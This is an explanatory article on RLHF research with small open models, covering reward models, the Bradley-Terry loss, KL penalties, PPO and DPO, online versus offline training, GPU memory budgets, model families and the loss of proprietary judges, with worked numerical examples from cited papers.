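# Open small language models as policies and reward models in RLHF research

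## What do the policy and the reward model do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. Training on a large body of text makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at giving answers that people want. RLHF uses comparisons because nobody has a formula for "helpful" or "a good summary", but most people can look at two answers and pick the one they prefer.

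In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning and means a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that response. It replaces human raters during training because they could not rate responses as fast as the policy generates them. For one summarisation task, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 60,000 human judgements, while their policy generated two million responses in a single training run (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

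RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and for a while it was nearly all that developers did to a model after its initial training on text. It is now one part of that work, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF belongs to the preference part, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Outside the large laboratories, most published research on RLHF uses small open models as both the policy and the reward model.

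### One Reddit post through three stages

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) laid out a pipeline that much later work copies, and it includes an example short enough to follow through that pipeline. A 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that he has his first ever date the next day. He met the girl at a festival, and they are going to cycle for half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and asks what to bring and what to do there.

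Two models summarise the post. In summary A, the poster has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B adds that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that they are cycling, and that he feels nervous and excited. Stiennon and colleagues don't report which summary a human preferred, so this example assumes that a labeller picks B.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a model that has already learnt to continue text and train it on examples of the task, here Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the human summary. Summary A came from a model at this stage, and it is passable. But SFT trains the model to copy all the human summaries equally, including the poor ones, and does not distinguish an invented fact from an unimportant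 choice of word. A frozen copy of the finished SFT model, called the reference policy, is used later as a fixed point of comparison.

In the second stage, labellers see a post with two summaries and choose the better one, and the reward model trains on their choices. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model usually begins as another copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It starts with the SFT model's language ability and only has to learn to score summaries.

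The third stage trains the policy against the reward model. The policy starts from the SFT model and writes its own summaries of posts. The reward model scores each summary, and training shifts the policy towards summaries that score well. This stage needs posts but no human-written summaries, and no person takes part. Summary B came from a model that had been through this stage. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model one token at a time towards a given text, while RLHF works on whole responses and also trains the model to avoid some of them.

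### Turning comparisons into scores

Labellers give choices, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one over the other. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the predicted preference is

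$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model gives summary B a score of 1.4 and summary A a score of 0.4, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that B would be chosen $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, of the time. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose B, but 1.31 if the labeller chose A, in which case the training step pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly.

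The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of the beach post changes no predictions, so a score of 1.4 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also do not determine how scores for one post relate to scores for another. Developers often set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

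The 73% prediction can also be checked against people's real choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports such a check at Anthropic. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted percentages closely matched how often people chose the higher-scoring response. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The predictions became less trustworthy at high scores, which is where the third stage drives the policy. Some of the uncertainty also comes from disagreement between people. In the summarisation project, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed only about 73% of the time.

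### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

If the policy did nothing but chase the score, it could wander into text that the reward model has never seen and rates wrongly. RLHF therefore maximises a compromise:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. The KL divergence is measured in nats, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per nat.

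In the beach example, suppose that training has made summary B twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which reduces B's score from 1.4 to 1.1.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model trained. In tasks where labellers judged only the style of a passage, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, by holding the policy close to the original model. The right strength for the penalty is not settled. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001, so that a drift of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1, and suspected that they could have dropped the term. Ivison, Wang and colleagues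 (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that tuning the coefficient mattered.

Ordinary gradient training cannot maximise this objective directly, because sampling a token is a discrete step with no gradient. The usual alternative is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The reward model gives one score for the whole summary, so it is hard to tell which of the thirty-odd tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Tokens after which things go better than predicted become more probable. The value model makes the updates less noisy but requires memory for one more model. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, it was as large as the policy and started from the reward model's parameters. A standard PPO run thus uses four models. The policy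 and the value model change during training, while the reference policy and, in most set-ups, the reward model stay frozen.

### Why DPO needs no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times KL has the form

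$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference policy, raise the probability of high-scoring responses, lower that of low-scoring ones, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to 1. Nobody can use this recipe as it is, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can read the equation backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Put what remains into the reward-model loss and the result is the DPO loss:

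$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This loss has the same form as the second-stage loss, but it uses the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy in place of the reward model's score. The policy also serves as the reward model, so there is no separate one to train. Training requires no value model or text generation, but it still requires the reference policy.

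At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied preference for B over A is 50%. To raise it to 73% with $\beta$ at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10, which means B must become about 22,000 times more probable relative to A. The change per token is much smaller because it is spread over a whole summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that the median length in the comparison data is 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones. If the change is split evenly between two summaries of these lengths, each token of B becomes about 17% more probable on average and each token of A about 15% less.

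DPO and the PPO pipeline have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the comparisons cover the responses that matter. The second condition is more likely to fail. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which labellers compared responses of a certain length before training made the policy write longer ones. The comparisons then no longer determine a single best policy, and different algorithms can produce different policies. A separate reward model can still score the longer responses, though perhaps badly, whereas standard DPO never uses them.

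### On-policy, offline and online

Training is on-policy when it uses responses from the current policy or a very recent copy of it, and offline when it uses a fixed preference dataset collected in advance. Online feedback means scores or preferences that arrive during training, for responses the policy has just produced. PPO is on-policy and uses online feedback, while standard DPO is offline. Even if DPO's comparisons were originally sampled from the SFT model, the policy moves away from them with every update. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that many preference datasets contain responses from other models, so the data doesn't match the policy even before training starts.

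The DPO loss can also be used on data collected during training. In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses, a reward model or another annotator ranks them, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss.

The word "online" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In the sense just given, the responses are newly generated but the reward model may be frozen. In the second sense, people (or whatever replaces them) keep supplying new preference labels, and the reward model also changes during training. Singhal and colleagues make this distinction, describing ordinary RLHF as online with respect to the policy but not the preferences.

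Ziegler and colleagues used the stricter sense of "online". In their online runs, they kept collecting labels on the policy's latest samples and retrained the reward model 19 times. Their "offline" runs used PPO with a frozen reward model, which Guo and colleagues would call online. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on new human comparisons. They called this "online" but acknowledged that their use of the word was unconventional.

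Papers still use "online" differently. *Humanline* (2025) applies the term whenever the policy produces the samples and some source of feedback, such as a learned reward model, labels them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses it only for procedures that gather new preferences with the changing policy and refit the reward to them. To interpret a claim that online training helps, a reader has to find out whether the reward model was frozen or updated.

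A frozen reward model learnt from an earlier policy's responses, so as the policy changes, it scores text that is less and less like its training data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta gathered new human preferences on the latest chat model before each new round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly. Updating the reward model this way requires more labels. Singhal and colleagues try to reduce the number needed by using a limited set of trusted labels to update the reward model, which then ranks a much larger number of pairs for the policy.

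### Small models, open-weight and fully open

"Small" here means roughly 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Singhal and colleagues used models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion. By comparison, the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or retrain it. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can see what it was trained on and, with enough hardware, repeat the training. The Pythia models that Huang and colleagues used are fully open. Llama 2 is only open-weight, because Meta did not release the text it was trained on. Models often combine the two. Tülu 2, the starting point for Ivison and colleagues, is Llama 2 fine-tuned on published data, so outsiders can inspect the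 fine-tuning data but not the original training data.

OpenAI ran the founding RLHF experiments on language models, using its own models. Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. All of these would count as small today.

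## Why use open small models instead of proprietary ones?

OpenAI could run those founding experiments because it owned the models and could change any part of them. Researchers elsewhere need much the same access to repeat or vary the work. A subscription to a stronger proprietary model does not provide that access. The largest open models do, but most groups cannot afford to train them repeatedly.

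### What an experiment has to do with its models

Training needs gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. To test a new loss, a researcher has to implement it and compute its gradients through the whole model. The KL penalty and the DPO loss also need log-probabilities for individual tokens, including the reference policy's log-probabilities for text it did not generate. An interface that reports probabilities only for a model's own output cannot supply the latter.

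To make a reward model, a researcher has to alter the network itself, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) did this in *OR Else* with a Llama model of about 1.2 billion parameters. They trained a small network, with about a million parameters, to turn the 2,048 numbers the model computes at the last token of a response into a score.

Other people also have to be able to check the result. The model must stay the same, since a silent update between two runs could account for any difference between them. It also helps if researchers publish their trained models, or checkpoints. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), which tests a form of PPO that needs fewer computing resources, reused the SFT model and reward model published by the AlpacaFarm project and reran only the third stage.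 AlpacaFarm's own PPO model was also available for comparison with the new policy.

Open weights make it possible for researchers to release the models they train, but do not ensure that they will. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) published every SFT model, reward model and final policy from the experiments in their paper on *trlX*, a software library for RLHF. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) published the scores from their runs in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, but not the trained models, because they lacked storage.

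### What a fine-tuning service allows

Some proprietary developers will train their models on a customer's data for a fee, but OpenAI is closing the service it has run for years. A May 2026 update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced that new users could no longer join. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an OpenAI email that a customer quoted on the company's developer forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. According to one forum user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supervised tuning was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement tuning to o4-mini.

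Even for customers who still have access, OpenAI's fine-tuning service meets few of the needs of an RLHF experiment. Customers can use only the training methods OpenAI has chosen, so they cannot try a new loss, and they cannot replace the output layer to make a reward model. The tuned model stays on OpenAI's servers, so they cannot publish a checkpoint, and it runs only until OpenAI retires the base model, as OpenAI's *Deprecations* page explains. OpenAI's terms have also long forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, which matters to anyone who uses a GPT model to write or rank training data for an open one.

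A proprietary fine-tuning service would still be the better tool for some questions. Someone who wants to know how GPT-4.1 behaves after tuning on a particular dataset doesn't need access to gradients, and can't find out by experimenting on a small Llama model. But researchers studying how a reward model's errors affect the policy need to control both models.

### How much memory PPO needs

Researchers use open models because they need access to them, and small ones mainly because GPU memory is limited. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the models in a training run have to fit on one or more such cards.

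Most training uses the Adam optimiser in mixed precision. Each trained parameter takes 2 bytes for a 16-bit working copy and 2 for its gradient. It takes another 12 for three 32-bit numbers: a precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that Adam keeps of its gradients. That makes 16 bytes. A frozen parameter needs only the 16-bit copy, or 2 bytes. For PPO with four models of equal size, the sum per parameter is

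$$\underbrace{16}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{16}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{reference}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{reward}} = 36 \text{ bytes}.$$

| Set-up, all models the same size | Bytes per parameter | At 1B | At 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16 | 16 GB | 110 GB |
| Offline DPO | 18 | 18 GB | 124 GB |
| Online DPO with a reward model | 20 | 20 GB | 138 GB |
| PPO | 36 | 36 GB | 248 GB |
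| PPO with LoRA | about 8 | 8 GB | 55 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, one shared copy for policy, value model and reference | about 4 | 4 GB | 28 GB |

These figures leave out the working memory for generating text and the activations, which are intermediate results kept to calculate gradients. Even without counting these, one H100 could hold full PPO only up to about 2.2 billion parameters. At 6.9 billion, PPO needs at least four H100s. Online DPO needs less memory, mostly because it has no value model to train.

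The last two rows use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million entries, LoRA might add the product of a 2,048 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 2,048 matrix, where 16 is called the rank. Together these two matrices have 65,536 entries, 1.6% of the original number, and only these entries need gradients and Adam's extra numbers. Because the original parameters do not change, the policy, the value model and the reference policy can share one copy of them.

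In experiments, LoRA has greatly reduced memory use, though by less than the small share of trained parameters would suggest, probably because activations still take up memory. Havrilla and colleagues found that using LoRA to train 0.03% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's parameters cut memory use to a third. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, LoRA reduced the number of A100 GPUs needed for PPO from eight to two.

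It is less certain whether LoRA changes the result of an experiment. The two-GPU version of PPO performed slightly better than the eight-GPU one. On an easy task, steering the sentiment of text, Havrilla and colleagues reached the maximum reward even with a rank of 1. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes another RLHF library, warns that LoRA can reduce performance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without LoRA and found little difference. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) skipped full PPO training because of its "extreme cost", so it could not measure LoRA's effect.

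### Smaller reward models, offloading and time

Using a smaller reward model in PPO also shrinks the value model, since developers usually initialize the value model from the reward model. The policy and value model each take about 16 bytes per parameter, and the frozen reference and reward models each take about 2, so full PPO needs about $18P + 18R$ bytes for a policy with $P$ parameters and a reward model with $R$. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, replacing a reward model of the same size with a 1-billion-parameter one lowers the total from 248 GB to 142 GB. The same change saves only about 12 GB in online DPO, which has a frozen reward model but no value model.

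Researchers can also move some of the data off the GPU. Hu and colleagues list full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with four RTX 4090s, consumer cards with 24 GB each. Their library can store the Adam optimizer's values in ordinary computer memory, which saves 12 bytes of GPU memory for every trained parameter. PPO then needs 12 bytes per parameter on the GPUs instead of 36, or 84 GB of the 96 GB available. That leaves little room, but the library can also move the frozen models off the GPUs when they are idle.

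PPO is slow as well as memory-intensive, because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training, one token at a time. When Hu and colleagues profiled a 7B Llama 2 model, generation took 80% of the training time. They reduced that share by dedicating GPUs to generation. In their 16-GPU set-up for a 7B model, four GPUs trained the policy, four trained the value model, two held the reference policy, two held the reward model, and four only generated text. Offline DPO avoids generation during training, which is one reason the largest sets of low-compute runs tend to be offline.

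### What cheap runs buy

Every training run depends on random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a difference between two methods could be luck, but researchers must be able to afford the repeats.

Li ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The runs and their evaluation used about 235 H100-hours, which Li prices at about $705. The comparison with the most runs covered 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Those 100 runs took 30 GPU-hours, and no variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO. Online training took far more compute. Nine online runs at 0.5 billion parameters, the smallest size, took 54 GPU-hours, while fifteen SFT and offline runs took 1.5 GPU-hours.

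Repeating runs was especially useful when Li found that a standard PyTorch component for ordering the data had used the same default seed in every run. As a result, supposedly different runs of SFT and the main offline methods were nearly all identical. Li fixed the error and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three different seeds each. These 15 runs take about 5 GPU-hours and cost about $15.

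Comparing methods on a single seed can be misleading. In the corrected runs, KTO, an alternative to DPO that learns from separate good and bad responses instead of pairs, solved 48.9%, 51.3% and 53.2% of a set of school maths problems with its three seeds. DPO solved 48.2%, 49.4% and 49.6%. With only one seed per method, KTO could have scored anywhere from 0.7 points below DPO to 5 points above it.

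In the larger comparison, Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants finished with identical losses for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy listed for every variant. The corrected runs are safer evidence of how large the noise is.

Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama models using 142 combinations of model, dataset and DPO settings, mostly to test whether the best learning rate and $\beta$ at one model size also work at another (often they do not). Training took 8,454 H100-hours and evaluation 3,395, for a total of 11,849, excluding failed jobs and the SFT stage. At Li's price per hour, this would cost about $35,500. They used only one seed for each combination, so they could not measure how much the results vary between seeds.

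Mahadik and colleagues used about 50 times as much computing as Li, although many of the models were of similar size. Li's training set came from 7,473 maths problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per example, while their main dataset had 258,622 preference pairs, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A small model therefore needs little computing only if the data and evaluation stay small too. Model size still matters a great deal when everything else is equal. The same nine combinations of settings took 202 H100-hours on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 922 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

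### Choosing a model family

Open models differ in what researchers can do with them. The table lists the families that appear most often in small-scale RLHF research. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of a model saved during its original training on text, before any fine-tuning.

| Family | Released | Sizes up to about 8B | Licence | Training data published | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
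| GPT-2 | 2019 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | Modified MIT | No | No |
| Pythia | 2023 | Seven, from 70M to 6.9B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2024 | 1B, 3B, 8B | Meta's own | No | No |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 | 2024, 2025 | 0.5B to 8B | Apache 2.0, except the 3B model of Qwen 2.5 | No | No |
| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 2024, 2025 | 135M, 360M, 1.7B, 3B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | 2024, 2025 | 1B, 7B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |

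The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify a model and publish the result. Meta's licence also allows this, but with conditions. For example, the name of a published model derived from Llama 3.1 or 3.2 must begin with "Llama". Licences can differ even within one model family. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model has a research licence that excludes commercial use.

GPT-2 and Pythia are now mainly of historical interest as policies, because newer models of the same size write much better. Pythia is still unusually suitable for isolating the effect of size, since all its sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. In 2023, Havrilla and colleagues trained Pythia policies at several sizes to repeat OpenAI's summarisation work.

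Recent experiments mostly use Qwen and Llama. Li used Qwen 2.5, Rane and colleagues used Llama 3.2, and Mahadik and colleagues used Qwen3 with some Llama models for comparison. All three projects date from 2026, but none trained a model released that year. Qwen is convenient because it comes in several closely spaced sizes, and its models make much more capable policies than Pythia. But outsiders cannot search its training data for the test questions. SmolLM and OLMo allow that check but come in fewer sizes.

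Many of these models also come in an "instruct" version, which the developer has fine-tuned to answer requests. Li started with one, as did Rane and colleagues, which saved them the SFT stage. But the developers of Llama and Qwen had already put these versions through preference training, so the reference policy in such an experiment is not a pre-RLHF model. Mahadik and colleagues avoided this problem by running SFT themselves on Qwen3 base models, using nearly two million examples published for Olmo 3. As with Tülu 2, outsiders can inspect only the fine-tuning data.

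### What a one-card experiment gives up

*OR Else* shows how large the savings can be, since Rane and colleagues ran every experiment on a single consumer graphics card with 16.7 GB of memory. They tested whether a smoother loss could replace the abrupt cut-off that PPO uses to limit updates, comparing their version, PPO-OR, with ordinary PPO. They also made the same change to GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model.

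Full PPO with four 1.2-billion-parameter models would need about 43 GB of memory. Rane and colleagues used about 6 GB, with a brief peak of 10 GB at the start. They trained the policy with LoRA, which left about four million parameters to update. They stored the frozen models at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, and made the value model a single small layer on top of the policy. One run took between 22 and 77 minutes, depending on the method. If the repeats took as long, running all four methods with three seeds each would take about nine and a half hours.

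The average reward score at the end of training was 0.195 with ordinary PPO and 0.500 with PPO-OR. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.305 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 58% that a PPO-OR response is preferred to an ordinary PPO response. But the reward model is weak. It scored the preferred response higher in only 60 to 61% of pairs from its own training data, where guessing would give 50%. A policy could gain 0.3 points from such a model without people liking its answers any better, and Rane and colleagues do not claim that people would prefer the PPO-OR responses.

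They also compare their set-up with common practice in larger projects:

| Part of the experiment | Common larger-scale practice | *OR Else* |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A separate stage for the task | None; starts from an instruct model |
| Policy training | All parameters, or LoRA chosen to suit the model | LoRA with rank 16 |
| Reward model | Chosen by its accuracy on unseen preferences | Small scoring network on a frozen 4-bit model |
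| Prompts | Separate sets for the reward model, the policy and the final test | One source for both models, possibly overlapping |
| GRPO | Group size and response length chosen by experiment | Two responses per prompt, at most 64 tokens each |
| Final test | Independent judgements on new prompts | Last training score from the same reward model |

Only some of these compromises follow from the GPU's limited memory. Rane and colleagues could fit only two responses per prompt, and they estimate that eight would need 18 to 20 GB. This limit may well affect the GRPO results, where the new loss scored slightly lower than the old one (0.457 against 0.488). But setting aside some prompts for a final test and checking the reward model on unseen pairs take no extra GPU memory. The runs were also short enough to allow more than three seeds. The weakest parts of the evidence are therefore the easiest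 to fix, and a better experiment on the same GPU would still use a 1-billion-parameter model.

The card cannot settle whether the result holds for larger models. Rane and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison at about 1, 3 and 7 to 8 billion parameters before drawing any conclusion about very large ones.

### When the judge disappears

An experiment with an open policy and an open reward model can still depend on a proprietary model for evaluation. To find out whether training worked, researchers often use a strong language model as a judge, which compares finished responses but plays no part in training. Hu and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4 to compare their 7-billion-parameter policies with the SFT model on 160 prompts. The PPO policy won 63.5% of the time and the DPO policy 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 points.

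Companies regularly withdraw proprietary models. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave about three months' notice that it would shut down the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on 10 August. An OpenAI email that a user copied into *Deprecation notice* lists more shutdowns for July 2026, including several versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI also plans to close its Evals platform, on which customers set up and ran their tests, on 30 November 2026.

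Once a proprietary judge is no longer available, nobody can repeat its comparisons or add a new policy to them, though the published win rates remain a correct record of its decisions. Suppose a new method wins 66% of its comparisons with the SFT model under a replacement judge. The difference between that and Hu and colleagues' 63.5% could come from the new method, the new judge, or both. To compare the methods, researchers need the replacement to judge the old responses too. This is easy if the original researchers saved those responses, and still feasible if they published the trained policies, which can generate new ones. If they published only the win rates, someone has to train the policies again.

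Saving a proprietary model's outputs can also preserve part of a test that depends on it. AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Mahadik and colleagues used, compares each policy's answers to 805 prompts with stored GPT-4 answers, which will remain available after GPT-4 is withdrawn. To judge the answers, Mahadik and colleagues used two open-weight models, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Anyone can keep copies of both, although running them takes far more hardware than running a 1-billion-parameter policy.

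They also used the two judges to test how much the choice of judge matters. Both judges ranked the same nine DPO settings at each model size. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the rankings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This agreement suggests that a conclusion at these sizes could hold with a different judge, though it does not prove that people would choose the same way, because two judges can share a bias. At 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, so a ranking at that size might not hold if the judge that produced it became unavailable and had to be replaced.

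## How does a reward model give feedback while the policy trains?

A reward model gives each response a single score, which the training algorithm uses to change the probabilities of individual tokens. PPO has the most elaborate procedure for this, and other algorithms use the same scores but skip some of its steps.

### From prompt to score

In their open version of OpenAI's summarisation work, Huang and colleagues draw 512 Reddit posts at the start of each PPO step. The dataset has 116,722 posts and a full run uses a million prompts, so each post comes up eight or nine times, and the policy writes a new summary each time.

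The policy generates exactly 53 tokens per post, the length of the longest human summary in the SFT data. Most summaries finish earlier, with a special end-of-text token. The code cuts the response there and fills the remaining places with padding, which later calculations skip. The training library verl, for example, excludes every token after the end token when computing the update. The reward model takes the post and the shortened summary, and the code reads the model's output at the end token.

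The reward model outputs a number at every token, but only the number at the end token is a score. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?", a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. The loss for training on human comparisons used only the end-token output, so it did not train the other outputs to reflect people's preferences. A summary that reaches the 53-token limit before finishing has no end token, so its score is undefined.

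The usual remedy is to give every unfinished response the same low score. Huang and colleagues use −1 and suspect that OpenAI did the same in its summarisation work. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar rule in 2019, scoring a continuation −1 unless it had a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. Penalising unfinished responses also discourages rambling, since long responses are more likely to hit the length limit.

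Giving unfinished responses a score of −1 penalizes them only if finished responses usually score higher. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to an SFT model's summary and 2.9 to a PPO model's summary of the same post. A policy that mostly wrote summaries scoring −3.4 could raise its reward by never finishing them. The score for unfinished responses therefore has to suit the reward model's scale. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used −1 when training models to write short summaries and −10 when training a chatbot.

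The policy also has to learn to stop writing. Many programmers use the end token as padding to avoid defining another token. But SFT code ignores padding, so it ignores the real end tokens too, and the model often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

### The KL penalty, token by token

PPO code usually applies the KL penalty to each token by comparing the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. A 2023 Hugging Face post by Huang and colleagues on OpenAI's original RLHF code gives an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". The reward model's score for the response is 0.4, and β is 0.15, the starting value in the original code.

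| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Log-probability, policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Change | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Change × −0.15 | 0.050 | 0.006 | −0.095 |
| Reward model's score | – | – | 0.4 |
| Token reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |

The post shows the penalty being added to the score, which would reward the policy for drifting and give the word "would" 0.495 instead of 0.305. The 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues and the table both subtract the penalty, as the RLHF objective requires.

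The comma gets a small bonus for becoming less probable because a single token's contribution to the KL divergence can be negative, even though the divergence itself cannot. For the whole response, the three changes add up to 0.261 nats. The penalty is 0.039, which reduces the original 0.4 to 0.361.

The log-probabilities must also come from the distribution the policy sampled from. Developers often sample at a "temperature" below 1, which makes probable tokens even more probable, so the code must apply the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left this out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

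OpenAI's 2019 code started β at 0.15 and adjusted it during training to reach a target KL divergence, which was 6 nats in the stylistic tasks. Lambert gives the rule in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. The code calculates the percentage by which the KL divergence is above or below the target, caps it at 20% in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of the result. At 9 nats, the KL divergence is 50% over the target, which is capped at 20%, so β rises by 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. Runs with different seeds then end up with about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare. Huang and colleagues kept β fixed at 0.05 in their Pythia experiments, and according to Lambert, developers who use a penalty at all now normally give β a small fixed value.

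### From token rewards to an update

PPO uses the value model's predictions to share the credit for the final 0.4 with earlier tokens. With $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ for the reward that the value model still expects just before that token, PPO computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}.$$

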